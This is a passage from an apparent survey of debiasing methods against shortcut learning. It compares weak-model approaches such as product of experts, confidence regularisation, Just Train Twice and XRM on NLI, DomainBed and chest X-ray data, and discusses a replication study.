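The experiment may understate how well debiasing with a weak model works in practice, because a weak model given the full input could have learned both shortcuts, as Utama and colleagues' undertrained models did on MNLI. But a weak model may still miss some shortcuts, and a test set for one shortcut cannot show whether the main model now relies on another.

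### Transfer to other datasets

Researchers can look for such side effects by testing the model on other datasets for the same task, which probably have different biases. Utama and colleagues tried four inference datasets without tuning on any of them. Confidence regularisation gained an average of 1.1 points with an undertrained weak model, compared with 0.4 with the handcrafted overlap features. Most of the 1.1-point gain came from SICK, a dataset of simple descriptive sentences, and the average gain on the other three was 0.4. With annealing, the average gain across all four was again 1.1, spread a little more evenly.

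Sanh and colleagues used a small weak model with PoE and got more extreme results in both directions, with a clear gain on science questions and a larger loss on the diagnostic set of linguistic phenomena. These results don't show that the type of weak model caused the difference, because the two groups also used different training data, losses and ways of selecting models. Utama and colleagues tested transfer only with confidence regularisation, the mildest of their three losses, so their test does not show how PoE or reweighting with an undertrained model would transfer.

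Pezeshki and colleagues tested transfer on images with DomainBed, a benchmark in which a model trains on pictures from several sources, such as photographs and sketches or cameras in different places, and is tested on a source it has not seen. They used XRM's groups with CORAL, a method that makes a network's features similar across environments. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy on the worst test source was 46.7% for ordinary training, 49.3% for CORAL with the true sources and 49.4% for CORAL with XRM's groups. XRM again matched the human labels, but there was much less to gain than on Waterbirds or CelebA. Researchers chose those two datasets because one known feature misleads networks badly, whereas DomainBed's sources differ in many ways at once.

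On a medical dataset, the gain in worst-group accuracy is larger, but so is the loss in average accuracy. The task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, and the source is the biased feature. Qiu and colleagues report that ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 4.4% and an average accuracy of 95.3%. *Just Train Twice* raised worst-group accuracy to 52.3% but lowered average accuracy to 64.2%, while AFR reached 56.0% and 70.1%. With two possible labels, a worst-group accuracy in the fifties is little better than guessing at random. Even retraining the last layer with group labels reached only 59.8%, so the weak model's errors are not the main obstacle here.

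### Repeating the experiments

Mendelson and Belinkov had to retrain the debiased models before probing them. They put all the methods into one codebase and averaged the results of five runs, which makes their study a useful replication.

With a small weak model and PoE, accuracy on FEVER's symmetric test set rose from 56.0% to 61.0%, almost exactly the gain that Sanh and colleagues had reported. On HANS, the same combination again helped with word overlap. But on non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis is a contiguous part of the premise, it reached only 13.2%, compared with the 35.7% that Sanh and colleagues had reported. The debiased focal loss reached 45.9% on these pairs.

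Results with the undertrained weak model were harder to reproduce. With confidence regularisation, accuracy on FEVER's symmetric set rose by only 0.2 points, compared with the 3.0 that Utama and colleagues had reported from a higher baseline. In some experiments, training with PoE or focal loss against an undertrained model did not converge at all. Mendelson and Belinkov attributed this to greater sensitivity to the choice of weak model. The way they chose settings may have contributed, because for combinations that nobody had reported before they used in-distribution accuracy, the kind of criterion that had worked so badly for *Just Train Twice*.

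Recent tests add little on this point. The 2026 study of PoE on SNLI used a hypothesis-only bias model instead of a weak one. Cao and colleagues found no improvement from *Just Train Twice* or *Learning from Failure*, but their comparison covered only small synthetic tasks.
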